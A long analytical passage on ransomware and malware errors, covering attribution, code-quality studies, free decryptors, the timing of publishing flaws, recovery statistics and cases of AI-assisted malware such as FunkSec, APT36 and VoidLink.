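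South Korea's response to the Phrack leak also shows how much a defender can do without identifying the attacker. Asia Business Daily's *Signs of Onnara System Hacking Detected in July* reports that the interior ministry confirmed in October 2025 that someone had broken into Onnara, the government's internal document system, through its remote-work service. By then the ministry had added a telephone check to the login, blocked the reuse of old sessions and cancelled the few stolen certificates that were still valid. It named no country. The intrusion had reportedly lasted about three years, according to The Korea Herald's *E-government holes* (2025), so finding it helped the government more than knowing KIM's nationality would have.

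Knowing which country was behind an attack does matter for diplomacy and deterrence. The Diplomat suggests that Seoul may have kept quiet partly because it wanted better relations with Beijing, which a mistaken accusation could have damaged. But a correct accusation also does harm if no penalty follows. CSIS's *South Korea’s Integrated Cyber Defense Framework* argues that South Korea has repeatedly blamed North Korea without penalizing it much, and that this weakens Seoul's threats. Lazarus has kept working since the charges against Park. In November 2026, Cyfirma linked it to hackers who had finished a list of 216 potential targets in ten countries three weeks earlier.

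## What a mistake shows about an attacker's capability

If US prosecutors are right, the same North Korean team carried out both the Bangladesh theft and the WannaCry attack. Anyone who judged the team by the misspelling "fandation" and the unregistered web address would have greatly underestimated its capability.

Mistakes are still some evidence of an attacker's capability. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* assesses an operation by its mistakes, along with its speed and the ambition of its mission, and treats repeated or serious errors as signs of a less sophisticated effort. In one of its examples, a 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, the intruders wiped many computers, but their poor understanding of the network limited how far their destructive program spread.

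Malware sophistication is hard to define. Porcella, Wadhams and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing and Codifying Malware Sophistication* that researchers use the word to mean complexity, stealth or novelty. They propose defining it as the specialised knowledge and effort that went into a program. Nobody can yet measure either directly, so they suggest a partial substitute, which is to measure the program's quality by its reliability, security, maintainability and flexibility, four characteristics from an international software standard.

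Porcella and colleagues' scheme for rating malware's sophistication leaves out whether the program does what its makers intended, because analysts don't have the makers' specification. This is a large gap for studying attackers' mistakes, because a mistake can only be judged against what the attacker was trying to do. The scheme has also not yet been tried on real malware, and there is no public collection of malware rated by sophistication to test it against.

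### How well malware is written

In *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers*, Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino compared the source code of 658 leaked malware projects with that of 249 ordinary open-source projects: 100 popular Python packages, 100 popular JavaScript packages and 49 security tools. Automatic checkers, which look for known kinds of weakness without running the code, flagged at least one weakness in 591 of the malware projects (90%).

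This is weak evidence of poor skill. The study gives no comparable figure for the ordinary projects, because the researchers expected most of the alarms there to be false, and the same checkers can raise false alarms about malware too. Many of the most common alarms concerned untidy code, such as variables that the program never uses or instructions that it never runs. A program with these faults may still do everything its author wanted. None of the 20 most common categories covers predictable keys or lost nonces, the errors that decided whether ransomware victims got their files back. About 2,500 alarms could matter more, because they concerned failures to check what users send to a database or web page, which can let outsiders into a criminal's web panel.

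The study estimates that the median malware project took 0.40 person-months, or about eight working days for one person. The estimate comes from COCOMO, a formula for predicting the cost of software from its length:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

The median length was 183.33 lines, which the formula converts to 0.40 person-months however hard the lines were to write. A program cannot have a third of a line, so the measuring tool seems to have averaged the files within each project. If so, 0.40 person-months is the effort for a typical file, and whole programs took longer. The study also reports that malware authors and ordinary programmers both produced about 450 lines of code per person-month. But the formula gives roughly that rate for any code of this length, so the result is not evidence of how fast either group works.

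The findings on maintainability are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median malware project scored 33, compared with 36 for the JavaScript packages and 29 for the Python ones. Short programs tend to score well, which inflates malware's scores. Malware also had fewer explanatory comments and hardly any of the structures that make code easy to reuse. But when Vouvoutsis and colleagues grouped all the projects by their measurements, malware and ordinary software overlapped too much to separate clearly. They compare the typical malware author's style to that of a hobbyist working alone.

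These findings describe only malware whose code leaked. The figures for length, complexity and maintainability cover only the 463 of the 658 projects that could be measured, and they exclude extreme values. Most of the malware was written in C or C++ and most of the ordinary software in Python or JavaScript, so some of the differences may come from the languages.

Earlier research also found malware's code quality unremarkable. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) compared 456 malware samples from 428 families, dating from 1975 to 2016, with nine well-known open-source programs. Malware's functions were only slightly more complicated, and its code was only slightly easier to maintain. Malware did get much larger over time. Viruses of the early 1990s rarely exceeded 1,000 lines, while some programs from 2007 onwards had tens of thousands. Calleja and colleagues describe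 this as nearly tenfold growth per decade, although the rate they calculated, 11% a year, gives only about threefold.

*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with 6,032 Windows malware programs from the code-sharing site GitHub. It found that malware had become more complex and more standardised, but that the same kinds of defect had persisted for years. The average program had 5,721 lines and took an estimated 17.5 person-months to develop. A few very large programs can raise an average more than a median, but that probably does not explain the whole gap between 17.5 and 0.40.

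Criminals sold exploit kits commercially, so the kits are a useful test of whether poor code means a poor product. A kit sits on a web server and tries to infect the computers of people who visit. Kotov and Massacci's *Anatomy of Exploit Kits* (2013) examined more than 30 kits and found that they used few vulnerabilities, in a rather unsophisticated way. The kits were better at helping customers avoid detection and manage their traffic. Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues' *EKHUNTER* (2015) found over 180 security flaws in 16 of 30 kits. Blackhole, one of the best-known kits, still cost about $1,500 a year. Its customers were paying for infected computers, and flaws in the server code mattered to them only if somebody attacked the server.

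Code reuse makes it even harder to infer skill from a flaw. Li and colleagues looked at the 20 programs that had borrowed the most code from Mydoom, a 2004 worm. One programming error appeared in 13 of them (65%), compared with 7% of all the C and C++ programs in the collection. The borrowers probably copied the error along with the code. It may show that they didn't check Mydoom's code, but someone else made the original error.

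Fraudsters who use phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake login pages, also depend heavily on other people's work. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Few had advanced functions, and their main components were often nearly identical. That makes many kits predictable and possibly easier to detect, but it also means a fault in a kit reveals little about the fraudster using it.

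### Ignorance, haste and thrift

Even when the faulty code is the attacker's own, it may come from lack of skill, haste or a decision not to pay for anything better.

The security company Sophos argued in 2015 that even some groups other researchers called advanced lacked skill. TechSpective's *Sophos finds many 'advanced' malware attackers lack coding skills* (2015) describes an attack program that worked against only one version of Microsoft Office, although 18 were vulnerable and minor changes would have covered the others. The Sophos researcher, Szappanos, concluded that the groups using the program barely understood it and were less skilled than mainstream criminals. But they still infected their targets, so they may have known which version those targets used and had no need to cover the other 17. Evidence that a group had tried to adapt the program and failed would be a much stronger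 sign of low skill than the fact that it had not adapted it.

Vouvoutsis and colleagues attribute the sparse comments and flat structure of malware to haste and secrecy rather than the programmer's personality. They think malware programmers work under time pressure and legal risk, and expect to throw the program away soon. This is plausible, but their data don't show how much time anyone had. If haste caused most of the flaws, programs that took more effort should have far fewer of them, but in their sample the number of alarms fell only slightly as estimated effort rose.

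Economics gives a reason to expect poor work from competent people. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the observation that attackers on the web were using only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities. In their model, an attacker pays a large sum once to develop a way of exploiting a vulnerability, and then earns money from machines that still have it. The number of such machines shrinks as their owners install updates:

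N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the total number of machines, θ is the share that had the vulnerability at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners fix it. While enough machines remain vulnerable, the attacker gains little by acquiring a second method. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will keep using methods that work, prefer simple ones and adopt new ones slowly. Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on records of two million attack signatures that the security company Symantec collected, and report that the data supported them.

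They studied how attackers choose vulnerabilities, but similar reasoning applies to the quality of attackers' code. Let p be the chance that somebody finds a fault and uses it against the attacker, L the income the attacker would then lose, and c the cost of finding and fixing the fault first. A purely commercial attacker will find and fix the fault only if p × L is greater than c. For most of the untidiness that automatic checkers flag, L is close to zero. For the bugs that Caballero and colleagues found in widespread malware, L was large, but p was small because hardly any defenders were looking for such bugs.

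This gives a rough way to tell whether an attacker was saving effort or didn't know better. VECT's lost nonces are hard to explain as saved effort, because they ruined file recovery, the only thing its affiliates had to sell. The attacker's response to being told about a flaw is also informative. CryptoWall's developers usually fixed flaws soon after researchers published them, so they had the skill to fix them once they knew about them. VECT's operators replied that there was no problem, which suggests that they either did not understand the flaw or were bluffing to keep their affiliates.

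State services also use ordinary methods on purpose to keep their best ones secret, as the Defense Science Board observed. The Belfer Center paper calls this the conservation of sophistication and notes that it also saves money. Equation, a group that is probably part of the US National Security Agency, had malware that could survive a complete wipe of the hard drive. Researchers believe the group used this ability only about five times, so most of its victims never saw its best work. Porcella and colleagues add that an advanced program can look simple to analysts because its makers designed it to defeat the usual analysis tools.

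### Coding well and hiding badly

An attacker can be good at one part of the job and poor at another, partly because different people do the parts. *A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) describes cybercrime as several distinct kinds of work, in which very few people invent new methods and most use tools that others made. The skills most cybercriminals develop are those of running a small business, such as marketing and dealing with customers. A group can rent excellent malware and still have nobody who is careful about logins.

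Programmers also learn of their errors sooner than people who are trying to stay hidden. A programmer who sees a program crash can fix it the same day. UglyGorilla was using that nickname in 2004 and may not have learned that it was a mistake until Mandiant published it in 2013. Hiding also requires everyone in a group to be careful every day, whereas one good programmer can write a good program.

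Some habits that improve code make hiding harder. Reusing tested code avoids new bugs, but it also leaves links between attacks that investigators look for. The makers of Project Sauron, a spying toolkit, used different servers and techniques for each target. This takes money and time, which even states have in limited supply. The Belfer Center paper cites Stuxnet as an apparent case of such a trade-off. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on an extensive replica of the target but took less care than some later groups to keep its code from revealing other operations.

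Coding and hiding are therefore worth rating separately. The Defense Science Board's and RAND's scales don't do this, because each gives an attacker a single level. The Belfer Center paper uses a scheme from David Aitel, a former NSA operator, that rates six parts of an operation, including testing and operational security. Stuxnet would score high on testing and lower on operational security.

### How far one error should change an estimate

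The weight of an error depends on how much more often less capable attackers make it. The rule that applied to KIM's language settings applies here too. If H stands for a highly capable group, L for any other group and E for a gross error in the group's tool, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | L) × P(L)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group in five is highly capable, and that 10% of highly capable groups and 50% of other groups have a gross error in their tools. Out of 100 groups, 20 are highly capable, and 2 of those have an error. Of the other 80, 40 do. If an analyst finds an error in a group's tools, the group is one of these 42, so the chance that it is highly capable falls from 20% to 2 in 42, or about 5%. If the analyst finds no error, the group is one of the remaining 58, of which 18 are highly capable, so the chance rises to about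 31%.

The table adds two cases in which AI coding tools reduce errors. In one, only the less capable groups make fewer errors, and in the other, every group's errors fall by the same proportion.

| Case | Error rate, capable groups | Error rate, other groups | Chance of high capability after an error | Chance after no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 50% | 5% | 31% |
| AI helps only the others | 10% | 20% | 11% | 22% |
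| AI helps both | 4% | 20% | 5% | 23% |

If AI helps only the less capable groups, the analyst learns less from both observations, because both chances move back towards the original 20%. If it helps everybody, the analyst learns as much from an error as before but will see fewer errors. In either case, a clean tool becomes almost useless as a sign of skill, and it was never a reliable one. *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (Guitton and Korzak, 2013) warned that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to establish where it came from. Researchers later mistook VoidLink, a toolkit that one developer built with AI, for the work of a team.

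If the group rented its tool, capable and incapable customers receive the same flaw, so the estimated chance of high capability should stay near 20%. Without AI, two independent errors would cut that chance to about 1%. But VECT's many faults may share a cause, such as a rushed release, in which case each further fault adds little evidence to the first.

The starting figure is also uncertain, because public descriptions exaggerate attackers' abilities. Collier and Clayton explain that victims want to avoid blame, police want to excuse failures or celebrate arrests, and security companies want to sell products. When the British telecoms company TalkTalk was hacked in 2015, the company spoke of ever more sophisticated attacks. The culprits included teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born. "No one is going to say they were breached by average hackers," an IBM investigator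 told Axios for *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019). The same article notes that persistence can get past good defences as well as technical skill can. An analyst who believes such descriptions will start by assuming that too many groups are capable.

### Operations that nobody finds

Error rates like those in the example would have to come from known cases, and an operation without mistakes is less likely to become known. Project Sauron ran for at least five years before anyone publicly reported it. Any toolkit its makers hid better may still be unreported. Collections of source code have a similar gap. Calleja and colleagues acknowledge that the more sophisticated programs, such as those used in targeted attacks, have not become public.

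Suppose that, in the example, investigators find every operation with a gross error but only half of the rest. Of the 100 groups, they find all 42 with an error and 29 of the 58 without. Errors then appear in 59% of known cases, although the true rate is 42%. The capable groups seem to err 18% of the time instead of 10%, and the others 67% instead of 50%.

Selection can also reverse what a clean record suggests about capability. Highly capable groups that make no gross error are probably the hardest to find. If investigators find one in ten of them, but half of the other groups that make no such error, the chance that a known group with a clean tool is highly capable falls from 31% to about 8%. Most of the clean cases on record would then come from ordinary groups that happened not to make a gross error.

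Other gaps in the record make attackers look more careful than they are. Flaws in a minor program may go unnoticed because nobody has examined it closely, and defenders who find a flaw may keep it secret, as they did with the one in Rhysida.

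## How often mistakes help defenders and for how long

No published figure measures how much harm attackers' mistakes prevent. The closest are a few ransomware counts, such as how many families have a free decryptor and how many victims pay. These cover only part of the benefit defenders get from mistakes, since nobody keeps a comparable count of malware crashes or careless logins by attackers.

### How many decryptors there are

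The decryptor website No More Ransom opened in July 2016 with four tools. Three years later it had 82, covering 109 ransomware families, according to ITPro's *Europol's free ransomware decryption tools save businesses £88m*. By July 2022 there were 136 tools for 165 variants, according to *Hit by ransomware?* (2022), a press release from Europol, the European Union's police agency. The head of Europol's cybercrime centre gives slightly higher numbers in an undated presentation, about 140 tools and 167 families (Šileris, in *Public-private partnership in combating ransomware attacks*). One company, Emsisoft, made 68 of those tools, nearly half the total.

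More ransomware families have a decryptor than are now active, so dividing the first number by the second would give a share above 100%. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), an annual assessment of cybercrime, counts just over 120 ransomware brands active in 2025, while the list of decryptors has been growing since 2016 and includes many families that disappeared years ago. Some tools also work only on particular versions, as Emsisoft's *Hit by ransomware?* warns on its download page.

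Counts of people helped are also hard to use. By 2022, No More Ransom's tools had been downloaded over 10 million times, but only about 1.5 million people had decrypted their devices, according to eu-LISA (2022), an EU agency that supports the project. Victims may try several tools before one works, and researchers and criminals also download them. Kaspersky (2024) says nearly 2 million victims had been helped by the end of 2023. Kaspersky's own tools had only 360,000 downloads, so the larger figure presumably covers the whole project.

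Most of these victims were probably home users or very small businesses. In 2019 Europol estimated that the tools had cost criminals $108 million. One family, GandCrab, accounted for $50 million of that and for 40,000 decryptions, or $1,250 each, which is a ransom for victims of that size. The headline totals therefore probably reflect a different crime from the attacks on hospitals and companies that now cause most concern.

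### Families, samples and victims

GandCrab was one of 109 families on the list but accounted for nearly half the estimated savings. Conversely, defenders can break most families and still help few victims. Suppose nine families have 100 victims each and a tenth has 9,100. If only the nine smaller families have a flaw, defenders can break 90% of families but help at most 9% of victims.

The usual direction of this error is unclear. A large gang can pay for better programmers, but more researchers examine its software, so they are more likely to find any flaws.

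Early measurements of weak ransomware counted samples, which are even further removed from victims. For *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2015), Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues ran 1,359 samples from 15 families that circulated between 2006 and 2014. Only 73 (5.4%) encrypted any files, and most of the others just locked the screen. More than a third of all samples could delete files, but they used ordinary deletion, which leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them. The team also found the unlock code inside 18 of the 23 samples of Seftad, a family that stopped the computer from starting.

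These figures make early ransomware look weaker than it was. Two families, Urausy and Winlock, supplied 61% of the samples, partly because their makers kept altering the programs to avoid detection. When Kharraz and colleagues counted distinct variants instead of samples, 13% encrypted files. A locked screen that an expert could remove was not necessarily a mistake, since it could still frighten people into paying a couple of hundred dollars. CryptoLocker, which did encrypt files, made up only 2.4% of the samples but infected about 250,000 computers.

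### Decryptors that need no flaw

Some free decryptors use keys that police seized or that the gang gave away, so a free decryptor doesn't prove that the ransomware's programmers made a mistake. GandCrab's developers released keys for Syrian victims in 2018, and in July 2019 the FBI published master keys for several later versions.

In February 2024 police in several countries took over the servers of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware operations. No More Ransom's *Decryption Checker for Lockbit 3.0 Ransomware* describes two programs for LockBit's victims. One compares the victim's identification number with a list of keys that police have recovered. The other looks for files that a different technique might restore, though that technique recovers only part of the data at best. According to the guide, the tools can't help everyone. That June the FBI said it had more than 7,000 LockBit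 keys and asked victims to come forward, so police may have the right key without knowing who needs it.

Other cases are hard to classify, such as the Phobos ransomware decryptor that Japanese police released in July 2025, five months after an international operation against the gang (The Record, *Japanese police release decryptor for Phobos ransomware after February takedown*). It is not publicly known whether the tool relies on seized keys, a flaw, or both. US prosecutors had counted about 1,000 victims since 2019, while the Japanese police referred to more than 2,000 cases worldwide, according to MLex's *Japanese police develop tool to restore data encrypted by Phobos ransomware* (2025).

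The operation against Hive is the clearest contrast with a coding error. From July 2022 to January 2023, the FBI had secret access to the gang's network. Agents copied decryption keys and gave them to more than 300 victims who were then under attack, and over 1,000 more keys to earlier victims. The US Justice Department estimated that this spared victims $130 million in ransom demands, or about $100,000 per key.

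Researchers who find a flaw usually have to wait for victims to hear about them, but the FBI could see whom Hive was attacking and contact those organisations directly. This mattered a lot because only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack to the authorities, according to the FBI's director at the time, Christopher Wray. Correcting Hive's encryption would have defeated the decryptor that Korean researchers released in June 2022, but it wouldn't have ended the FBI's access. The FBI has said little about how it got in. A lapse by someone in the gang may have helped. If so, some of these rescues were also made possible by attackers' mistakes, though not by bad cryptography.

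### How long a flaw stays useful

A flaw stops helping new victims once the developers fix it and their affiliates switch to the corrected version. It can go on helping earlier victims for years if they kept their encrypted files. A 2019 Phobos victim might have had to keep them for six years.

TeslaCrypt first appeared in early 2015. Version 2.0, released that summer, protected the key needed to restore each file so weakly that free factoring programs could recover it. Loeb (2016) describes how researchers quietly helped victims for as long as they could. Version 3.0 fixed the flaw in January 2016. Nobody outside the gang knows how its developers learned of the problem, but volunteers had been running a support forum for victims, which the developers could presumably read. Many files encrypted by earlier versions remained recoverable. In May 2016 the gang shut down and released its master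 key, so victims of the corrected version who had kept their encrypted files could recover them too.

A flaw in Mallox lasted longer. Avast's free tool works on files that Mallox encrypted in 2023 or early 2024, and Avast says the developers fixed the flaw around March 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Avast Releases Free Decryptor for Mallox Ransomware*. The flaw could therefore have helped new victims for up to about 15 months. Avast announced the tool in October 2024, about seven months after the fix. The announcement could not harm new victims, because the flaw was already fixed, but it came too late for anyone who had already paid or wiped the machine.

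DarkSide's flaw lasted for a much shorter time. Emsisoft's Fabian Wosar and another researcher, Michael Gillespie, noticed it and began to look discreetly for victims, as ProPublica's *How A Private Security Outfit Helped Cyber-Criminals* recounts. A month after they noticed it, on 11 January 2021, Bitdefender announced a free decryptor. The next day, DarkSide's operators said they had fixed the problem and thanked Bitdefender for pointing it out.

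Four months later DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid the gang about $4.4 million. Keeping the flaw secret might well not have helped Colonial, though ProPublica's account links the two events. DarkSide would have had to leave the flaw unfixed until May, and Colonial would have had to find the two researchers. The decryptor Colonial bought reportedly ran so slowly that the company relied mostly on its own backups, so a free one might have made little difference.

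In these cases and Rhysida's, defenders could use the flaw for between a month and a little over a year. That range may not be typical, because it excludes any flaws that gangs fixed before defenders noticed them.

### Helping quietly or publishing a tool

Whether secrecy rescues more victims than publication depends mainly on how quickly the gang would fix a published flaw and how many victims secret help can reach. Suppose a gang attacks ten organisations a month, roughly the rate at which Rhysida listed victims, and its flaw would stay open for nine months if nobody announced it. The other numbers are invented. Secret help that reaches 20% of the 90 victims over those nine months rescues 18. A public tool might reach 80% of victims, but if the gang fixes the flaw within a week, only about two new victims benefit. Secret help would then rescue more even if it reached only 3% of the 90.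 If the gang takes three months to fix the flaw, the public tool rescues 24, and secret help would have to reach 27% of the 90 to match it.

Wosar assumes that gangs fix a flaw quickly once it is published. He told ProPublica that publishing has become riskier as ransoms have soared and gangs have grown richer and more skilled. A gang with millions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to correct its software the same day. Bogdan Botezatu's objection to secret decryptors, in Route Fifty, is stronger when a gang soon learns of its flaw anyway, as TeslaCrypt's did, so the two men could both be right about different gangs.

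The example leaves out people attacked before the tool appeared. Helping them is the strongest reason to publish the tool at some point, because it may be the only way they learn that their files are recoverable. Defenders can help victims privately until the gang fixes the flaw, then publish. But waiting harms victims who pay or throw their files away in the meantime, and who have no say in the decision.

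Companies also have commercial reasons to publicize a discovery or keep it secret. Rob McLeod of the security company eSentire called it a "calculated decision" in which a marketing department wants to announce the discovery loudly and researchers want to say nothing. If only one firm can decrypt the files, it can charge for doing so. Secrecy also makes fraud easier, because a client cannot easily check a private claim. In the MonsterCloud case, the alleged markup was $11 million, according to Arghire.

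As a compromise, the LockBit programs check whether recovery is possible but don't restore any files. Anyone can download them, and they display an email address that victims have to write to for help. LockBit's developers can run the programs too, but they learn less from them than they would from a complete decryptor.

### How many victims pay or restore from backups

A decryptor is most useful to an organisation that has no other way to get its files back. The best recent figures on how organisations recover their data come from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which covers 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases. Of the organisations whose data was encrypted, 66% used backups to recover it, 48% paid and got data back, and 2% recovered nothing. Since 98% recovered something, at least 16% must have both used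 backups and paid.

The Sophos survey does not list free decryptors among the methods of recovery, so it cannot show how often victims used them. It also leaves out home users and organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which probably made up much of No More Ransom's total.

Other sources report lower payment rates. Coveware found that 23% of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low in the second quarter of 2026. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, put the rate for 2025 at 28.8%. Much of the gap arises because the companies count different victims. Sophos's 48% covers only organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted, while Coveware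 also counts clients who suffered only data theft, and just 15% of those clients paid.

These rates affect estimates of how much decryptors save victims. Europol's GandCrab figure works out at a full ransom for each decryption, as though every victim would otherwise have paid. If only a quarter to a half would have paid, the true saving was a quarter to a half of Europol's figure. That estimate may be too low, because people who look for a decryptor probably lack backups, which makes them more likely to pay. A decryptor would also have saved Sophos's respondents some of the average $1.7 million they spent on recovery, apart from any ransom.

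Some gangs have stopped encrypting files and only threaten to publish what they steal, according to Kaspersky's *State of ransomware in 2026* (2026), so a decryptor doesn't help their victims. It is unclear how common this is. Coveware reports that groups focused on data theft made up a significant part of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, but in Sophos's survey only 2% of attacks involved extortion without encryption. The Sophos figure may be too low, because Sophos asked about ransomware and companies that had suffered only theft may not have thought the question applied.

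### A rough estimate of victims spared

A simple product shows how these pieces fit together:

victims spared = N × u × f × r × b

N is the number of attacks that encrypt files, and u is the share of them that use ransomware with a usable flaw. Of those attacks, f is the share in which defenders find the flaw, r is the share of victims they then reach in time, and b is the share of those victims who have no usable backups. The values in the table are illustrative, and only the last is based on good data.

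| Term | Illustrative value | Published data |
|---|---|---|
| N, attacks | 1,000 | Partial. Police reports and gangs' leak sites both miss many victims |
| u, usable flaw | 10% | None by victim, only counts of families and samples |
| f, flaw found | 50% | None, since nobody can count undiscovered flaws |
| r, reached in time | 40% | Isolated cases, such as the fifth of Hive's victims who reported |
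| b, no usable backups | 50% | Fairly good. In Sophos's survey, 34% did not recover from backups |

Of the 1,000 attacks, 100 involve a flawed program, and defenders find the flaw in 50 of those. They reach 20 of those victims in time, and 10 of the 20 have no backups. Mistakes in the encryption therefore spare 10 victims, or 1% of the total.

Replacing the 50% for backups with Sophos's 34% lowers the result to about seven victims. The other three shares matter much more because they are closer to guesses. Halving all three in the original example gives about one victim, and doubling them gives 80.

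The shares also depend on one another. Crude ransomware may mostly hit small firms, which are less likely to have good backups or to hear about private help. An average for all victims would then be too low for b and too high for r.

No More Ransom's figures provide a rough check. If free decryptors rescued only 1% of victims, the 1.5 million successful decryptions by 2022 would imply 150 million attacks in six years. That seems far too many, even allowing for home computers. Either free decryptors rescued a much larger share of victims than the example suggests, perhaps because a few very common families had flaws, or the total includes many rescues that relied on seized keys or counts some people more than once.

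Estimating how much money the ten victims saved adds further uncertainty. If half of them would have paid the median ransom in Sophos's survey, $769,000, the mistakes saved them about $3.8 million in total. If those victims would instead have paid the median ransom among Coveware's clients in the second quarter of 2026, $150,000, the total is $750,000.

The product leaves out mistakes that stop an attack before it encrypts anything. When Marcus Hutchins registered WannaCry's web address, he protected an unknown number of computers whose owners never needed a decryptor. One such mistake may protect more people than decryptors help in years, but these mistakes are too rare for anyone to estimate how often they happen.

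## What AI coding assistance does to errors in malware

Defenders can rescue more victims when more malware has flaws they can use. Some malware is now AI-assisted, meaning that a language model wrote some or all of its code. AI assistance is unlikely to reduce all errors equally, because programmers learn of some errors within seconds and of others only when a researcher publishes them.

Syntax errors are the easiest to remove. A compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code with syntax errors and reports where they are. A coding agent, a system in which a model edits files and runs programs, can read that report and revise the code until it compiles. It can do the same when a program crashes on a second operating system or fails a test. Models can also translate a program into a language its author doesn't know, and write tests the author would otherwise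 have skipped.

A guessable key like Rhysida's produces no error message. A missing feature can go unnoticed if nobody tries to use it, and an author who can't read the code has to rely on the model's description of it. Coding assistance could therefore produce malware that breaks down less often but is just as likely to have a hidden flaw. It could also add flaws by letting people release programs they couldn't have written on their own.

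### FunkSec, an inexperienced group with AI help

FunkSec appeared in late 2024 and claimed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that the people behind the group were probably inexperienced and had probably used AI to write their tools. The scripts FunkSec gave away had detailed comments in perfect English, while its members wrote only very basic English elsewhere, and the ransomware's source code showed a similar pattern. According to Gen Digital's Ladislav Zezula, the group put AI's contribution at about 20% of its operations.

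AI help did not hide the group's inexperience. The ransomware called one function, which encrypts a folder and everything inside it, from five different places, where a typical program would call it once. Some of the repeated code contained the fixed value "RansomwarePassword123". One member posted screenshots that revealed a location in Algeria and left them up after an associate publicly pointed out the mistake. Another member asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data.

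Researchers disagree about whether FunkSec's ransomware worked. Zezula writes that the samples "mostly fail to work". In an interview quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FunkSec Ransomware Victims Can Now Recover Files with Free Decryptor*, Sergey Shykevich of Check Point said his team had tested the program and it did encrypt data. Both may be right, because FunkSec released new versions days apart and the two teams may have tested different ones. Some samples also relied on a picture stored on a public website, so a sample that ran in January could have failed later if the picture had disappeared.

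Gen Digital helped victims privately, in cooperation with police, and released a free decryptor in July 2025, when it considered the ransomware dead. The last known victim dated from March. FunkSec's website listed 113 victims, but that is a poor estimate of how many people needed the decryptor, because the first victims appeared there before the earliest known copy of the ransomware, and some of the supposedly stolen data came from older leaks.

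Zezula does not explain how the decryptor works. FunkSec used an established cipher from an existing code library, and Check Point Research found that it took its keys from Windows' secure random number generator, so any flaw was probably not the same as Rhysida's. The programmers may have mishandled the keys afterwards, or the police may have obtained some of them. Outsiders don't know which, so they can't say whether AI caused a flaw, or even whether there was one, and this makes FunkSec weak evidence that models write bad cryptography.

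### Ransomware its seller could not debug

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, described a seller in Britain who had used Claude to develop ransomware. From January 2025 the seller advertised the basic program on criminal forums for $400, a version with a web panel for managing victims for $800, and a tool that helps programs avoid detection for $1,200. Anthropic banned the account and judged that the seller could not have implemented the encryption, or fixed problems with it, without Claude.

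The ransomware combined the ChaCha20 cipher with RSA, came with a separate decryption program and included code to prevent crashes during encryption. Anthropic calls it capable malware but doesn't identify a buyer or victim, or report any test of whether the decryption program restores files. So the case doesn't show whether the ransomware had serious errors.

AI coding assistance might let an error survive. Someone who couldn't program used to have to rent ransomware from a developer who could, and a developer like CryptoWall's would usually fix a flaw once researchers had published it. A seller who depends on a model can ask it for a repair but can't independently tell whether the repair worked. If the model's provider bans the seller, the seller may have to use a weaker model or leave customers without support.

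The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Samples of this developer's malware appeared on a public scanning service within two hours of Claude generating them, which left little time to check the code, whoever uploaded them. A skilled author could have found more of the errors than the British seller, but checking would have used up time that Claude had saved.

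### APT36's unfinished tools

APT36, also known as Transparent Tribe, is a Pakistan-based group that spies mainly on the Indian government and its embassies. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Bitdefender reported that the group had begun to mass-produce malware with AI, creating new variants daily (Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, in *APT36*). They call this malware vibeware, after vibe coding, and link it to APT36 with medium confidence. The group's project files contained traces of AI code editors, and the programs' messages were full of emoji.

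Many of the programs had gaps that one test run might have revealed. One tool for stealing browser passwords still had a placeholder instead of its server's address, so it could never send anything back. Another program had a command to check whether an infected computer was still online, but the command first reset the record of the computer's last contact, so the computer always appeared to be online. The developers also seem to have wanted a central list of infected machines, but the program never filled it in. Schipor and colleagues describe such code as "syntactically correct but logically unfinished".

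The model may not have caused all of these errors. It is normal for a model to write a placeholder when it hasn't been given an address, and a person should then have replaced it. The operators also made many mistakes without AI, such as mistyping the commands they sent to infected machines.

APT36 also had little reason to avoid or fix errors. It usually put several programs on each victim's computer, written in different languages and communicating through different services, and kept its older, more reliable tools as a backup. If one program failed, the group could use another. The errors may therefore reflect a decision to save effort more than a lack of skill.

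Schipor and colleagues call the change a technical regression, because APT36 had previously relied on established attack software. But the group now had programs in Nim, Zig and Crystal, languages that few programmers know, and one of its Zig tools seems to be a direct translation of a Crystal one. AI may have increased both the share of the group's programs that failed and the number that worked. Victims are affected by the number that worked, so a rising error rate does not necessarily mean they are safer.

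### VoidLink, a toolkit that seemed to need a team

VoidLink shows what a more capable developer can do with AI. It is a toolkit for attacking Linux computers, including those that run cloud services, and has more than 30 add-on modules. Check Point Research, which exposed it in January 2026, had at first thought a coordinated team had probably spent months on it (*AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026*, 2026).

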